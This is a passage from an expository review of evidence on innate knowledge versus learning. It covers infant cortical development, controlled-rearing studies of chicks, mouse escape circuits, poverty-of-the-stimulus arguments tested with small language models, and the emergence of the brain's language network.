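Their best evidence concerns the limbs. In rats, fibres from the primary motor cortex (M1) reach the spinal cord within days of birth, but stimulating M1 electrically does not move the limbs until about day 25. On day 20, neurons in the forelimb region of M1 fire after a movement, not before it, so they seem to sense movements caused by other parts of the brain. In kittens under 60 days old, stimulation produces movement at only 5% of the M1 sites tested, compared with about two thirds by three months. Human babies who have a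 stroke around birth usually show no paralysis at first, and the disabling effects typically take at least six months to appear.

The evidence about the eyes is less direct. Connections that V1 needs to influence eye movements through frontal cortex seem to develop after four months of age. In adults, an electrical signal in parietal cortex precedes planned eye movements, but six-month-olds lack it. The superior colliculus, in contrast, functions early, and stimulating it moves a kitten's eyes two days after birth.

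Newborns who had lost interest in bars tilted one way looked again when the bars were tilted the other way. Researchers in the 1980s thought that only visual cortex had neurons tuned to orientation, so they concluded that the newborns were using their cortex. That conclusion did not follow, because researchers later found such neurons in the superior colliculus and even the retina.

Blumberg and Adolph apply the same reasoning to number. A region of parietal cortex involved in adults' sense of number is also active in three-month-olds when the number of objects changes. They suggest this activity may come from signals from subcortical structures that produce the behaviour.

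Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults*, reply that adult thinking also depends on loops between the cortex and subcortical structures, so evidence of subcortical control is no reason to deny that babies are thinking. They add that cortical activity in infants under six months is already organised much as it is in adults. They suggest that the cortex may influence behaviour weakly from the start and more strongly over the first year. They acknowledge that this proposal goes well beyond the data, and say the same of Blumberg and Adolph's.

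Another group, led by Richard Aslin, objected that the case relied on rodents. In *Infant action and cognition*, Blumberg and Adolph (2023) point to their evidence from cats and humans and add macaques, in which M1 begins to produce movement at a similarly late stage. They estimate that human M1 is unlikely to influence movement before six months. But they found no study in any species that stimulated the cortex at different ages to find out when it begins to control the eyes, the ability that looking-time experiments depend on.

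Their two articles also differ on whether magnetic stimulation of M1 makes newborns move. The first says it does, but denies that this shows M1 contributes to ordinary behaviour. The second says the stimulation produces electrical activity in the arm muscles but no movement.

### Innate knowledge outside the cortex

Byrnes cites Blumberg and Adolph in support of learning from scratch, because his hypothesis requires a newborn's useful behaviour to come from outside the cortex. He admits that this kind of evidence is harder to use than it seems.

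The cortex's late control of movement removes an objection to his hypothesis, but doesn't show that the cortex has to learn. A cortex full of innate knowledge would also have no effect on behaviour if its output connections were immature. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would have to examine what the cortex represents before it can control movement, and whether those representations depend on experience.

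Spelke could therefore be right that infants have an innate sense of number while Byrnes is right about the cortex. Liu and colleagues cite evidence that subcortical structures respond to number even in adults, which makes this combination more plausible. A subcortical number system could also help train the cortex, as a crude subcortical preference for faces might.

The cortex could also have innate assumptions that are not innate knowledge, like those built into a convolutional network. A cortex whose architecture or learning rule favoured things that persist over time might learn about hidden objects within a few months. Baillargeon's results fit this explanation and an innate object system equally well.

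Looking-time experiments are hard to use as evidence about innate structure in the cortex, because newborns, who have had little chance to learn, may not use their cortex to control where they look. By four or five months the cortex may well have some control, but by then babies have had a great deal of experience. Stimulating the cortical eye fields of infant monkeys at different ages would show how early the cortex can move the eyes, and so whether it could control looking before much learning. If stimulation moved a newborn monkey's eyes, it would be much harder to attribute newborn looking to the brainstem alone.

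## Newborn animals raised without the relevant experience

Even a two-day-old baby has had experience that could have taught it whatever it seems to know. Researchers can't ethically withhold that experience from babies, but they can from some animals. In a controlled-rearing experiment, they control everything an animal sees from hatching until the test. If the animal responds in a specific way to the first moving thing it sees, it can't have learned that response by watching things move.

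Domestic chicks suit this method because they can be hatched in a dark incubator and can walk and feed themselves on their first day. They also imprint, meaning they become attached to a conspicuous object they see early in life and try to stay near it. Researchers can therefore measure where a chick walks instead of how long it looks. Some of the ambiguity of infant studies remains, because chicks in some experiments have approached a new display rather than the one they grew up with.

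### Preferences at first sight

For *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns* (2005), Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato hatched 765 chicks in total darkness. Two hours after hatching, each chick spent half an hour on a slow treadmill in a dark room. It then entered an 80-centimetre runway with a screen at each end, and the researchers recorded for six minutes which screen it stayed near. Each chick took only one test, and at least 95 chicks took part in each comparison.

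The screens showed 13 moving dots. In one display the dots marked the joints of a walking hen, which is enough for people to see a walking animal. The chicks preferred this display to the same dots rotating as a rigid object or dots moving at random. But they did not prefer it to a walking cat, a potential predator, or to a "scrambled hen", in which each dot moved as before but in the wrong position. So they evidently don't inherit a picture of a hen. Vallortigara and colleagues think they inherit a preference for semi-rigid motion, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others don't, like the points on an animal's leg and body.

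In earlier experiments, chicks came to prefer a stuffed hen over a box only after some activity, handling or exposure to a hen's calls. Walking on a treadmill in the dark teaches a chick nothing about how hens look, so an innate preference may need experience to trigger it, even when that experience doesn't determine what the animal prefers.

Chicks also prefer objects that speed up and slow down to objects that move at a constant speed, as if they favoured things that can move themselves. Other predicted preferences have not appeared, including the one tested in *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation*. In *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*, Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024) found that female chicks, but not males, preferred two hens shown as dots facing each other to two facing apart. They had expected this difference because male chickens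 are less sociable.

*The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) reports a test of face preference in 40 chicks raised alone in lit cages, with their eyes covered whenever anyone handled them. On the second day, the chicks chose between a photograph of a woman's face and a scrambled image with the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. Twenty-nine went to the face first, and on average the chicks spent 71% of their time near it, excluding time in the middle of the runway. Thirteen human newborns shown pictures of the same kind spent 78% of their looking time on the faces.

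A scrambled image is a weak control because it lacks any recognisable structure. But the same group had already shown that chicks prefer schematic faces to equally symmetrical patterns, whether or not the face has more features in its upper half. Top-heaviness, which may explain the preference in human newborns, therefore doesn't explain the chicks' preference.

### Face-selective neurons in chicks that had never seen a face

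In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) recorded from 540 neurons in the forebrains of week-old chicks. The experimenter wore a black mask, and the cages had no reflective surfaces. The chicks saw three dark spots arranged as two eyes and a beak, the same spots upside down or in a line, and parts of the face on their own. A neuron counted as face-selective if it responded differently to the upright face than to each of the six other patterns for at least a tenth of a second.

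Forty-three neurons, or 8%, met this standard. When the team randomly reassigned the labels on the trials, about 20 neurons appeared selective for any given pattern by chance. Another 39 neurons were selective for the beak alone, 33 for the inverted face, and 33 for the line of spots. The number of face neurons was statistically above chance, and most of the face neurons responded at least twice as strongly to the face as to the average of the other patterns (a few were inhibited to a similar degree). But the chick forebrain doesn't seem to contain a large population of cells that respond only to faces.

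The experiment does avoid one problem with the studies of face-deprived monkeys. The monkeys went months without seeing faces, which could have erased an early bias, while chicks need to be deprived for only a week.

### Number, or a bias to the left?

In 2015 Rosa Rugani, Vallortigara and two colleagues reported that three-day-old chicks associate small numbers with the left and large numbers with the right, as many people do. The chicks first learned to find food behind a central panel showing five dots. They then faced two panels, one on each side, showing the same number of dots. They tended to go left when both panels showed two dots and right when both showed eight. Chicks trained with 20 dots went left when both panels showed eight, which was smaller than their training number.

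People who read from right to left have a weaker or reversed version of this association, which had suggested that it comes from culture. In a commentary on the chick study, Drucker and Brannon (2015) offer the alternative that culture modifies something more basic. Culture can't be the only source of the association, because chicks can't read.

Shaki and Fischer (2015), in *Newborn chicks need no number tricks*, doubted that the chicks were using number. They argued that each control condition left at least one other cue, such as the dots' area, total edge or density, free to vary. Rugani, Vallortigara and colleagues (2016), in *Response*, pointed out that they had run three separate controls, including one that held constant the total area of the dots and the space they occupied. The controls make it unlikely that the chicks relied on any single cue other than number, but they could have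 used a combination of cues, as could the infants in Xu and Spelke's experiment.

The claim that chicks have a mental number line is less well supported than the claim that they notice number. Two other critics, Núñez and Fias, objected that the experiment did not demonstrate a line, and Rugani's group replied in *Piece of Evidence* (2016) that they had meant only an association between number and side. That association might not require any inherited knowledge of number. *Numbers Driving Space* (Felisatti, Macchinizzi and colleagues, 2026) describes a proposal that it comes from the right half of the brain, which tends to draw vertebrates' attention to the left. In that case, the chicks would inherit a lopsided brain and a way of comparing amounts. The result is therefore weaker evidence for an innate number system than the walking dots are for an innate sensitivity to motion.

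### Raising chicks with a single object

Justin Wood, a psychologist at Indiana University, has used controlled rearing to study what chicks have to learn. He raises them in white boxes 66 centimetres long with a screen on each of two opposite walls. Computers present the images and track the chick by camera day and night. The box contains no solid objects, and even the food is loose grain, which has no fixed shape. In the first week, the chick sees a single virtual object turning on one screen or the other. In the second week, it chooses between that object, often shown from an unfamiliar angle, and a new one.

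This is hard because turning an object can change its image more than replacing it with a different object does. Wood (2013) first reported in *Newborn chickens generate invariant object representations* that the chicks can nevertheless do it. Wood and Wood (2015) found in *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* that chicks could recognise an object from new angles after seeing just three images of it, taken 15 degrees apart, though less well than after seeing it move smoothly. Simple comparisons of the images, whether at the level of the retina or using V1-like edge detectors, could not account for their success.

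Chicks' ability to recognise objects depends on how the first object they see moves, which suggests that they don't inherit the ability complete. *The development of newborn object recognition in fast and slow visual worlds* (Wood and Wood, 2016) reports that chicks raised with a slowly turning object recognised it from new angles and at new speeds, but chicks raised with a quickly turning one did not. *A smoothness constraint on the development of object recognition* (Wood, 2016) reports similar trouble in chicks whose object did not change smoothly over time. The kind of object also matters. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* describes chicks that saw only a line drawing and still couldn't recognise it after more than 100 hours, while others succeeded with objects that had surfaces.

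We would expect these results from a learner that treats images arriving close together in time as views of the same thing. Successive images are similar and easy to link when an object turns slowly, but not when it turns quickly or jumps about. Such a learner would have a strong inductive bias about how the world changes but no knowledge of any particular object, much like a convolutional network before training.

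It is less certain that speed itself is the cause. Lemaire (2020), in *No evidence of spontaneous preference for slowly moving objects*, tried to reproduce a related claim by Wood, that chicks prefer to be near slowly turning objects. He found no reliable preference with one set of stimuli and a preference for the faster object with the others. Wood's videos for that study ran at 24 frames per second, and some chicks can detect flicker at up to 115 cycles per second. At 24 frames per second, an object that takes 5 seconds to rotate once moves 3 degrees between frames, while one that takes 1.25 seconds moves 12, so a chick may see the faster object as a series of jumps. Lemaire did not test recognition, and his chicks preferred the fast object at both high and low frame rates. But if the recognition experiments used similar videos, they may show that chicks need smooth motion rather than slow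 motion. Under either explanation, what the chicks could recognise depended on what they had seen.

### An expectation that four days of contrary evidence didn't change

The strongest result for innate structure among the chick studies described here comes from a later experiment by Wood and a team that included Spelke, the psychologist behind core knowledge. Byrnes describes it in *Woods’ new preprint on object permanence*. Eight chicks lived for four days with one virtual object that was never hidden. In the test, two screens appeared and the object moved behind one of them. All eight chicks spent more time near that screen, at least for the first half minute.

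In the second experiment, chicks spent their first four days watching the object go behind a screen thousands of times. When the screens came down, four chicks saw the object where it had disappeared, while the other four always saw it at the other screen, where it had moved unseen. Both groups later waited by the screen where the object had disappeared, and the researchers found no difference between them. With four chicks in each group, the researchers could have missed a small effect of experience, but in the second group, a learner without a strong bias should have come to expect the object at the other screen.

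Byrnes considers three explanations that are compatible with learning from scratch in the forebrain:

- The learning algorithm could have an inductive bias so strong that thousands of examples can't overcome it.
- Retinal waves could train the algorithm while the chick is still in the egg, since a dark incubator does not stop the retina's own activity.
- The behaviour could come from the midbrain, without any learning. The superior colliculus, which in birds is called the optic tectum, might keep a map of where there is something worth approaching.

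Byrnes favours the midbrain but calls this a hunch. A harder version of the first experiment is somewhat difficult to explain this way. A screen slid over to the object, covered it and slid back, and seven of eight chicks went to that screen. If they had simply remembered where the object was last visible, they would have gone to the middle of the room. Byrnes supposes that the map also shifts with movement in the scene, so it could follow the screen, but he couldn't confirm that the superior colliculus does this.

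### How a mouse escapes from a shadow

Researchers have traced in detail the circuits behind one unlearned response in mammals. A mouse runs for shelter or freezes when a dark disc expands overhead like the silhouette of a diving bird. *Visual spatial location influences selection of instinctive behaviours in mouse* reports escapes in 42 of 56 trials with the disc overhead, typically starting within half a second. When the disc expanded on a screen to the side, mice escaped in 36 of 68 trials and took about four times as long to start.

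These mice did not grow up under controlled conditions. They had never met a hawk, but they had lived in the light and had presumably seen hands reach into their cages. The case that the response is innate rests more on how specific it is and on its wiring:

1. Cells in the retina send signals directly to the upper layers of the superior colliculus.
2. Excitatory neurons in the colliculus pass on a measure of how threatening the disc is to the periaqueductal gray, a structure deeper in the midbrain. If the signal is strong enough, the mouse runs.
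3. Other neurons in the colliculus send signals through the thalamus to the amygdala, a structure involved in fear.

*Processing of visually evoked innate fear by a non-canonical thalamic pathway* (Wei et al., 2015) showed that activating the route through the thalamus was enough to produce fear responses, and that damage to the amygdala abolished the defensive responses to the disc. *Divergent midbrain circuits orchestrate escape and freezing responses to looming stimuli* (Shang, Chen et al., 2018) found two groups of collicular neurons with separate routes, one promoting escape and the other freezing.

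None of these steps requires the cortex, although the cortex can influence them. Visual, prefrontal and other cortical areas send fibres to the colliculus. *The Mouse Superior Colliculus* describes an experiment in which silencing output neurons in V1 made mice less likely to stop moving when a light flashed. A mouse could therefore inherit circuits outside the cortex that produce the basic response, and learn when to suppress it using a cortex with no innate information about birds.

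### From bird brains to the neocortex

Birds have no six-layered neocortex, and their forebrain processes sights and sounds in clusters of cells instead. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, from Wood's laboratory, argues that the circuits are comparable to those of the neocortex because the cells have similar shapes, connections and patterns of gene expression. Kobylkov and colleagues say, however, that the bird forebrain has no direct counterpart of the fusiform face area. Bird and mammal lineages separated about 300 million years ago, so some of the similarities may have evolved independently.

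If the bird forebrain is too different from the neocortex for its face-selective neurons to be evidence about the neocortex, then Wood's evidence that chicks learn to recognise objects is also of little use for understanding the neocortex.

Even if the two structures are equivalent, the chicks' preferences may come from elsewhere in the brain. Rosa Salva and colleagues note that damage to several parts of the forebrain impairs what chicks learn by imprinting, but no damage tested so far has removed their preference for a hen. They take this as indirect evidence for a route through the optic tectum. The forebrain region where Kobylkov and colleagues found face neurons gets much of its visual input by that route. In their review *Face detection mechanisms*, Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024) accept that the neurons might only be passing on a signal from a subcortical detector, because the chicks'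 brain activity distinguished the face from other patterns soon after it appeared.

They suggest the amygdala as a possible location for the innate face detector. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019), in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala*, found more active neurons in part of the amygdala after visually inexperienced chicks saw a stuffed hen. Byrnes counts the amygdala among the structures that learn from scratch, so an innate detector there would be a problem for his wider theory, though not for his claim about the cortex. The amygdala could also be receiving the signal from the tectum.

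Chicks prefer a face-like arrangement of features before they have seen any face. This answers a general objection to innate knowledge, that a detector for a particular arrangement of features is too sophisticated for a brain to build without experience. Zebrafish larvae, similarly, have a dedicated pathway for detecting small moving prey. Brains can inherit specific priors about what is worth approaching or avoiding, and probably about where hidden objects are. A mammal might hold such priors in its midbrain, amygdala or cortex, or in several of these. The chick experiments make an innate face detector in the human cortex more plausible, but they give no reason to expect it there rather than in the midbrain.

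## Whether children hear enough to learn grammar

Researchers can't use controlled rearing to study how children learn language, but the linguist Noam Chomsky argued that ordinary conversation already lacks some of the sentences children would need to work out their language's grammar. Since children learn the grammar anyway, he concluded that part of it must be innate. Linguists call this the argument from the poverty of the stimulus.

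### Two rules for asking a question

English speakers turn "The man is happy" into a question by moving the auxiliary (a helping verb such as "is", "can" or "will") to the front. A child who hears many such questions could infer either that speakers move the first auxiliary in the sentence or that they move the auxiliary in the main clause. The two rules produce different questions only when another auxiliary comes before the one in the main clause.

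| Statement | Moving the first auxiliary | Moving the main-clause auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| The man is happy | Is the man happy? | Is the man happy? |
| The man who is tall is happy | Is the man who tall is happy? | Is the man who is tall happy? |

The first-auxiliary rule looks simpler, because a child could follow it by scanning the words from left to right. To follow the main-clause rule, the child has to recognise "the man who is tall" as a single unit. Linguists call rules of this second kind structure-dependent.

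In *Structure Dependence in Grammar Formation*, Crain and Nakayama (1987) got thirty children aged three to five to produce questions like these, with prompts such as "Ask Jabba if the boy who is watching Mickey Mouse is happy". The children made mistakes, but Legate and Yang (2002) point out in *Empirical re-assessment of stimulus poverty arguments* that none of them moved the wrong "is", as in "Is the boy who watching Mickey Mouse is happy?" Such questions stay difficult for years. Ambridge, Rowland and Pine (2008) found that six- and seven-year-olds got only about 65% of them right.

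Pullum and Scholz (2002), in *Empirical assessment of stimulus poverty arguments*, set out the reasoning as a deduction:

1. Children learn their first language either by the general methods they use to learn other things, or with the help of innate information about language.
2. General methods cannot teach a child anything for which the child lacks crucial evidence.
3. Children do learn some things about their language without crucial evidence.
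4. Therefore, children have innate information about language.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. Pullum and Scholz dispute premise 3, but premise 2 is also open to doubt, because which evidence is crucial depends on the learner. A child who already groups words into phrases, perhaps after noticing that "he" can replace "the man who is tall", might never consider a rule that ignores phrases, and so would not need to hear any of the sentences that distinguish the two rules. The tendency to look for nested groups need not be specific to language, since people also organise plans and movements into parts within parts.

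### What Gold's theorem proves

Some cognitive scientists believed that E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem proved something like Chomsky's conclusion. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) shows that both supporters and critics have often misread the theorem.

Gold treats a language as a set of sentences. The learner hears one grammatical sentence after another, in any order and with any repeats, as long as every sentence in the language turns up eventually. Nobody tells the learner that a sentence is ungrammatical. After each sentence the learner guesses which language it is hearing, and it succeeds if it eventually settles on the right guess. To learn a class of languages, it must succeed with every language in the class, whatever the order of the sentences.

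Suppose that language L₁ contains only "I am very tired". L₂ adds "I am very very tired", L₃ allows up to three "verys", and so on without end. A further language, L∞, allows any number. No learner can learn this whole class:

1. Give the learner sentences from L₁ until it guesses L₁ and would stick to that guess. If it never does, continue forever, and it has failed to learn L₁.
2. Switch to sentences from L₂ until it settles on L₂, then to L₃, and so on.
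3. If the learner always moves on to the next language, it has been hearing L∞ all along but never stops changing its guess, so it fails to learn L∞.
4. If it ever stops moving on, keep giving it sentences from the current language. It never settles on the right answer, so it fails to learn that language.

This holds for every possible learner, including one with a perfect memory and clever strategies. But it doesn't show that any particular language is too complex to learn. A learner that guesses English no matter what it hears learns English by Gold's definition. Even the class in the example becomes learnable if we remove L∞, because the learner can then guess the smallest language that fits what it has heard. A learner therefore needs some limit on the languages it considers, but the theorem doesn't require that limit to be innate or specific to language.

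The theorem is also a poor model of childhood. Gold's learner has unlimited time but must succeed even when someone orders the sentences to mislead it. Children hear fairly normal conversation and need only learn a grammar close to everyone else's, but they have just a few years to do it, in which they hear about 4.3 million sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that isn't a problem for people who make calculators.

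Chater and Vitányi's *‘Ideal learning’ of natural language*, however, presents positive mathematical results about learning from grammatical sentences alone. Clark and Lappin (2013) argue that the important limit is the amount of computation needed to find a grammar, not a lack of information in what children hear.

### Counting the crucial questions

Pullum and Scholz thought linguists had accepted premise 3 without checking it. They asked anyone using the argument to do five things: describe exactly what children learn, identify the sentences that would teach it, show that a general learner could not learn it without those sentences, show that children do not hear them, and show that children do learn the rule. They examined four well-known cases and found that none met the standard. In one, children supposedly knew that English allows irregular plurals inside compounds ("mice-eater") but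 not regular ones ("rats-eater"). English speakers say "securities-dealer", so the rule is wrong.

Chomsky had claimed that people might go through most of their lives without hearing a question that distinguishes the two auxiliary rules. Pullum and Scholz found one among the first 15 questions in a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, and put the share at about 1% of all questions. They then estimated how many a child would hear by age three, using figures for the American families who talked to their children least:

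10,000,000 words ÷ 4 words per utterance = 2,500,000 utterances

2,500,000 × 30% that are questions × 1% = 7,500 crucial questions

If they were wrong by a factor of ten, the child would still hear 750.

Legate and Yang replied that parents' speech differs from the writing in the *Wall Street Journal*. They counted the crucial questions in recordings of adults talking to two children.

| Child | Adult sentences | Questions | Crucial yes/no questions | Crucial questions with words like "where" or "what" |
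|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nina | 46,499 | 20,651 | 0 | 14 |
| Adam | 20,372 | 8,889 | 0 | 4 |

A typical example was "Where's the other dolly that was in here?" To judge whether 14 was enough, Legate and Yang made a comparison with another thing English-speaking children learn at about three, which is to stop leaving out subjects. The best evidence that English requires a subject comes from sentences where "there" has no meaning of its own, as in "There is a cat outside". These make up about 1.2% of what adults say to children. The crucial questions make up 0.03% of the sentences Nina heard, a fortieth of that share, so Legate and Yang concluded that children hear too few to learn from.

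If 0.03% of 2.5 million utterances are crucial questions, a child hears about 750 of them by age three, which matches Pullum and Scholz's cautious estimate. The two sides therefore agree on the rough number and disagree about whether it is enough. The number depends heavily, though, on whether questions like the one about the dolly count. MacWhinney searched about three million utterances addressed to children and found only one complex yes/no question.

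Legate and Yang's comparison assumes that the age at which children learn a rule depends mainly on how often they hear one particular kind of sentence. This may not be true if other kinds of sentence also teach children about phrases. Counting sentences is also limited because even thousands of correct questions would fit the rule "move any auxiliary you like". Legate and Yang add stranger alternatives, such as moving the auxiliary whose position in the sentence is a prime number. A child must have some reason to ignore such rules, and the dispute is over whether that reason is specific to language.

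### Language models on a child's ration of words

Researchers can test premise 2 by training a language model, which is a general learner, on text without the crucial sentences and seeing what it learns. The model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so it assigns a probability to every sentence. Researchers show it pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and count how often it gives the grammatical one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50%.

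Large models do very well on these tests. Their designers did not build in a grammar, so general learning can evidently acquire much of one from enough text. But Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues note in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) that children need fewer than 100 million words, while large models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times more. A construction too rare for a child to rely on may occur many thousands of times in a trillion words, so a large model's success doesn't show that a child could learn the same thing from what they hear.

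In the BabyLM challenge, teams compete to train the best language model on a fixed amount of text. The first round set limits of 10 million and 100 million words. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), only 39% of that text resembled what children encounter. Later work has extended the approach beyond English. More speech addressed to children did not consistently improve the models' grammatical learning in English, French and German.

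Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, applied this approach directly to Chomsky's argument. They trained models on 10 to 100 million words and based their largest collection on the 2025 BabyLM text. Three quarters of the smaller collections was transcribed speech, and the team made versions of these without the crucial sentences. They tested four constructions:

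- Questions: "Will the man who did read the book leave?" against "Did the man who read the book will leave?"
- Islands, parts of a sentence that a question word cannot come from: "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" against "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?"
- Binding, the rules for words like "herself": "The boy said the girl likes herself" against "The boy said the girl likes himself".
- "Wanna": "When do you wanna laugh?" against "Who do you wanna laugh?"

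The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The transformer is the kind of network behind modern language models. The five-word model only counts short sequences of words and cannot represent a clause.

| | Transformer, 10 million words, crucial sentences removed | Transformer, 50 million, removed | Five-word model, 50 million, removed | Transformer, 100 million, left in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
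| Questions | 55.7 | 53.8 | 56.9 | 51.9 |
| Islands | 68.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 | 81.5 |
| Binding | 52.8 | 65.1 | 43.1 | 73.1 |
| "Wanna" | 77.7 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 92.1 |

Yang and colleagues emphasise that the transformer scored above chance on all four constructions without direct evidence. But its scores on questions stayed close to 50% however much text it had, and the five-word model did slightly better, so the transformer had probably not learned the main-clause rule. The five-word model also scored well on "wanna", which suggests that short word sequences explain much of the transformer's success there. The results for islands and binding are better evidence that the transformer learned about structure. Putting the crucial sentences back made no consistent difference to those results, which counts against premise 2 for those two constructions.

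Adult writing seems to help models learn questions. Transformers trained on Wikipedia scored about 60% on them at every size, although Yang and colleagues say in their discussion that child-like text worked better. A score of 60% is still far below what children achieve. Researchers test children and models differently, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but children appear to learn most of these constructions from fewer words.

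The team then tried three ways to help small transformers learn grammar. They trained some on nested brackets before English, guided the attention of others by grammatical structure, and limited the memory of others at first to resemble a young child's. These changes improved the models' grammar overall but did not consistently help with the four constructions. Adding a bias towards structure is therefore not enough to make a model learn like a child.

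### Islands and their exceptions

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2024) made a stronger case for general learning in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*. They found that language models without built-in grammatical rules followed a range of island constraints, which linguists had long considered too abstract to learn from examples.

Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2024) replied that the models had missed the exceptions. People accept "Which letter did he burn after reading?" even though "after reading" is normally an island, because the letter is also what he burned. They reject "Which letter did he burn the envelope after reading?" They also accept "Which book did Ann read and Bob review?" but not "Which book did Ann read and Bob review the film?" *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) describes tests of eight models on both kinds of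 exception. Every model except Meta's LLaMA preferred the ungrammatical sentence in the vast majority of cases.

Exceptions to the island rule are a good test, because a model could pass the ordinary island tests with a rough substitute for the rule. Using a stricter test, Chang and colleagues (2025) also found that models trained on 10 to 100 million words of BabyLM text failed to learn two kinds of island. The positive results therefore don't show that ordinary input is enough for a general learner to acquire everything adults know about these questions.

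The failures mean only that certain networks did not learn the exceptions from certain texts, which doesn't show that children have innate knowledge of islands, either. To draw that conclusion, linguists would also need to meet Pullum and Scholz's last demand and establish when children learn the exceptions and how much they have heard by then.

### Languages that no human speaks

Chomsky has also objected that language models would learn an impossible language as easily as a real one. Such a language might make sentences negative by putting "not" after the third word, whatever that word is. If models learned such languages as readily as English, they would lack whatever leads children towards human grammars, and their success with English would be weaker evidence about how children learn.

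In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini and colleagues (2024) trained language models on altered versions of English and concluded that impossible languages were harder for the models to learn. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) reports new experiments that support this conclusion, using languages whose rules depend on fixed positions in the sentence.

The result does not seem to hold in general. *Biasless Language Models Learn Unnaturally* (2025) extended the method to other languages and found no stable boundary between possible and impossible ones. The model often learned a real language about as easily as its impossible variants, and sometimes less easily. *Studies with impossible languages falsify LMs as models of human language* (2025) points out that models easily learned several impossible languages but struggled with randomly shuffled ones.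 Random shuffling removes the patterns that any learner would use, so difficulty with it is not evidence of a human-like bias. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) also objects that Kallini and colleagues ranked their languages from less to more impossible without a principled measure.

A fairer experiment would compare two languages that are equally regular and predictable, one with rules about phrases and the other with rules about counting words. Tim Hunter (2025) criticised Kallini and colleagues for not making such a comparison. Current evidence suggests that language models share some preferences with people but do not reliably favour human languages.

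### How much bias does a child need?

Children need some innate bias to learn grammar, because countless rules fit any set of sentences and a learner with no preferences would have no reason to choose one over another. The transformer and the five-word model learned different things from the same text because their designs bias them toward different patterns.

It is much harder to say whether a general bias is enough. In its favour, transformers can learn nearly all of this grammar from enough text, and can learn something about islands and binding from a child's ration without direct examples. Children also have information that these models lack, such as what the speaker is looking at and what the sentence probably means. Yang and colleagues cite work in which information about meaning improved models' learning of question formation. (Vision can't be essential, since blind children learn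 to talk.)

The best argument for a bias specific to language is that no general learner described here has mastered question formation from child-like text. But the biases towards grammatical structure that researchers have tried did not solve the problem either. Ambridge, Pine and Lieven (2014) argue in *Child language acquisition* that innate grammar would not help children much with structure dependence or several other classic problems. A child born knowing that rules apply to phrases would still have to discover which strings of sounds are phrases.

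The evidence modestly favours a general bias, though a stronger or different one than standard transformers have. It is good evidence that innate grammar is not the only possible explanation for what children learn, but weak evidence that children have no innate grammar. The evidence would be much stronger if a model with no built-in grammar learned all four constructions and the exceptions to islands from 50 million words of realistic input.

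A bias specific to language would still be compatible with one cortical learning algorithm if the bias came from the connections or learning rates of particular areas. None of these experiments comes close to showing that the cortex holds grammatical rules before it has learned anything.

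## How language areas in the brain arise

If children do inherit a bias specific to language, it could be built into the cortex that adults use for language. This cortex consists mainly of areas on the outer side of the frontal and temporal lobes, usually in the left hemisphere. In *The language network as a natural kind within the broader landscape*, Fedorenko, Ivanova and Regev (2024) call these areas the language network.

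Researchers find the language network much as they find face areas, by subtracting the response to lists of invented words, such as "bizby" and "mape", from the response to sentences. These areas respond to speech, writing and sign language, and are active when people talk or type as well as when they listen. They do not respond to music, and they respond little or not at all to arithmetic, logic puzzles and computer code. In the comparisons that Fedorenko and colleagues present, every non-linguistic task produced at most half the response that language did. People with brain damage mostly limited to these areas can lose language but still reason and do arithmetic.

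The network can also be found without this subtraction. *Situating the left-lateralized language network in the broader organization* identified it in each person from areas whose activity rises and falls together, then found that it responded more strongly to meaningful sentences. Some researchers think a focus on particular areas is too narrow. Forkel and Hagoort (2024) argue in *Redefining language networks* that no single cortical area can account for language, which also depends on subcortical structures and the fibres that connect these regions.

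The word area is selective even though it can't have evolved for reading, so the language network's selectivity doesn't show that it evolved for language. To tell whether it did, we need to know how the network develops.

### Newborns, toddlers and four-year-olds

*Atypical early neural responses to native and non-native language in infants* summarises earlier work which found that language activates both temporal lobes soon after birth, and that the left side becomes more specialised for native speech over the first few months. In one study it describes, newborns already showed a slight left-sided bias for their native language but a right-sided bias for an unfamiliar one. Because the bias depended on the language, and fetuses can hear speech, it may come partly from learning in the womb.

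A brain area can respond to speech without processing language. Adults process speech sounds in areas separate from their language areas, and these respond whether or not the sounds mean anything. Infants only begin to link words to meanings at about six months. Olson, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore scanned children aged 19 to 36 months for *The emergence of the language system in the toddler brain*. The children watched *Sesame Street* puppets talking, sometimes with the speech played backwards to make it incomprehensible. Of the 89 toddlers who took part, 29 provided usable data.

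The left-hemisphere language areas responded more to normal speech than to reversed speech, though the effect was much weaker than in adults. The matching areas on the right showed no reliable difference. The researchers also calculated a laterality index from the share of each side's language areas that responded to language:

laterality index = (left − right) ÷ (left + right)

The index is 1 if only the left side responds and −1 if only the right does. If 5% of the left side responded and 3% of the right, it would be 0.25, which was the toddlers' average. The adults' average was 0.23. Individual toddlers' scores were not consistent from one scan to the next, so the study is better evidence about toddlers as a group than about any one child.

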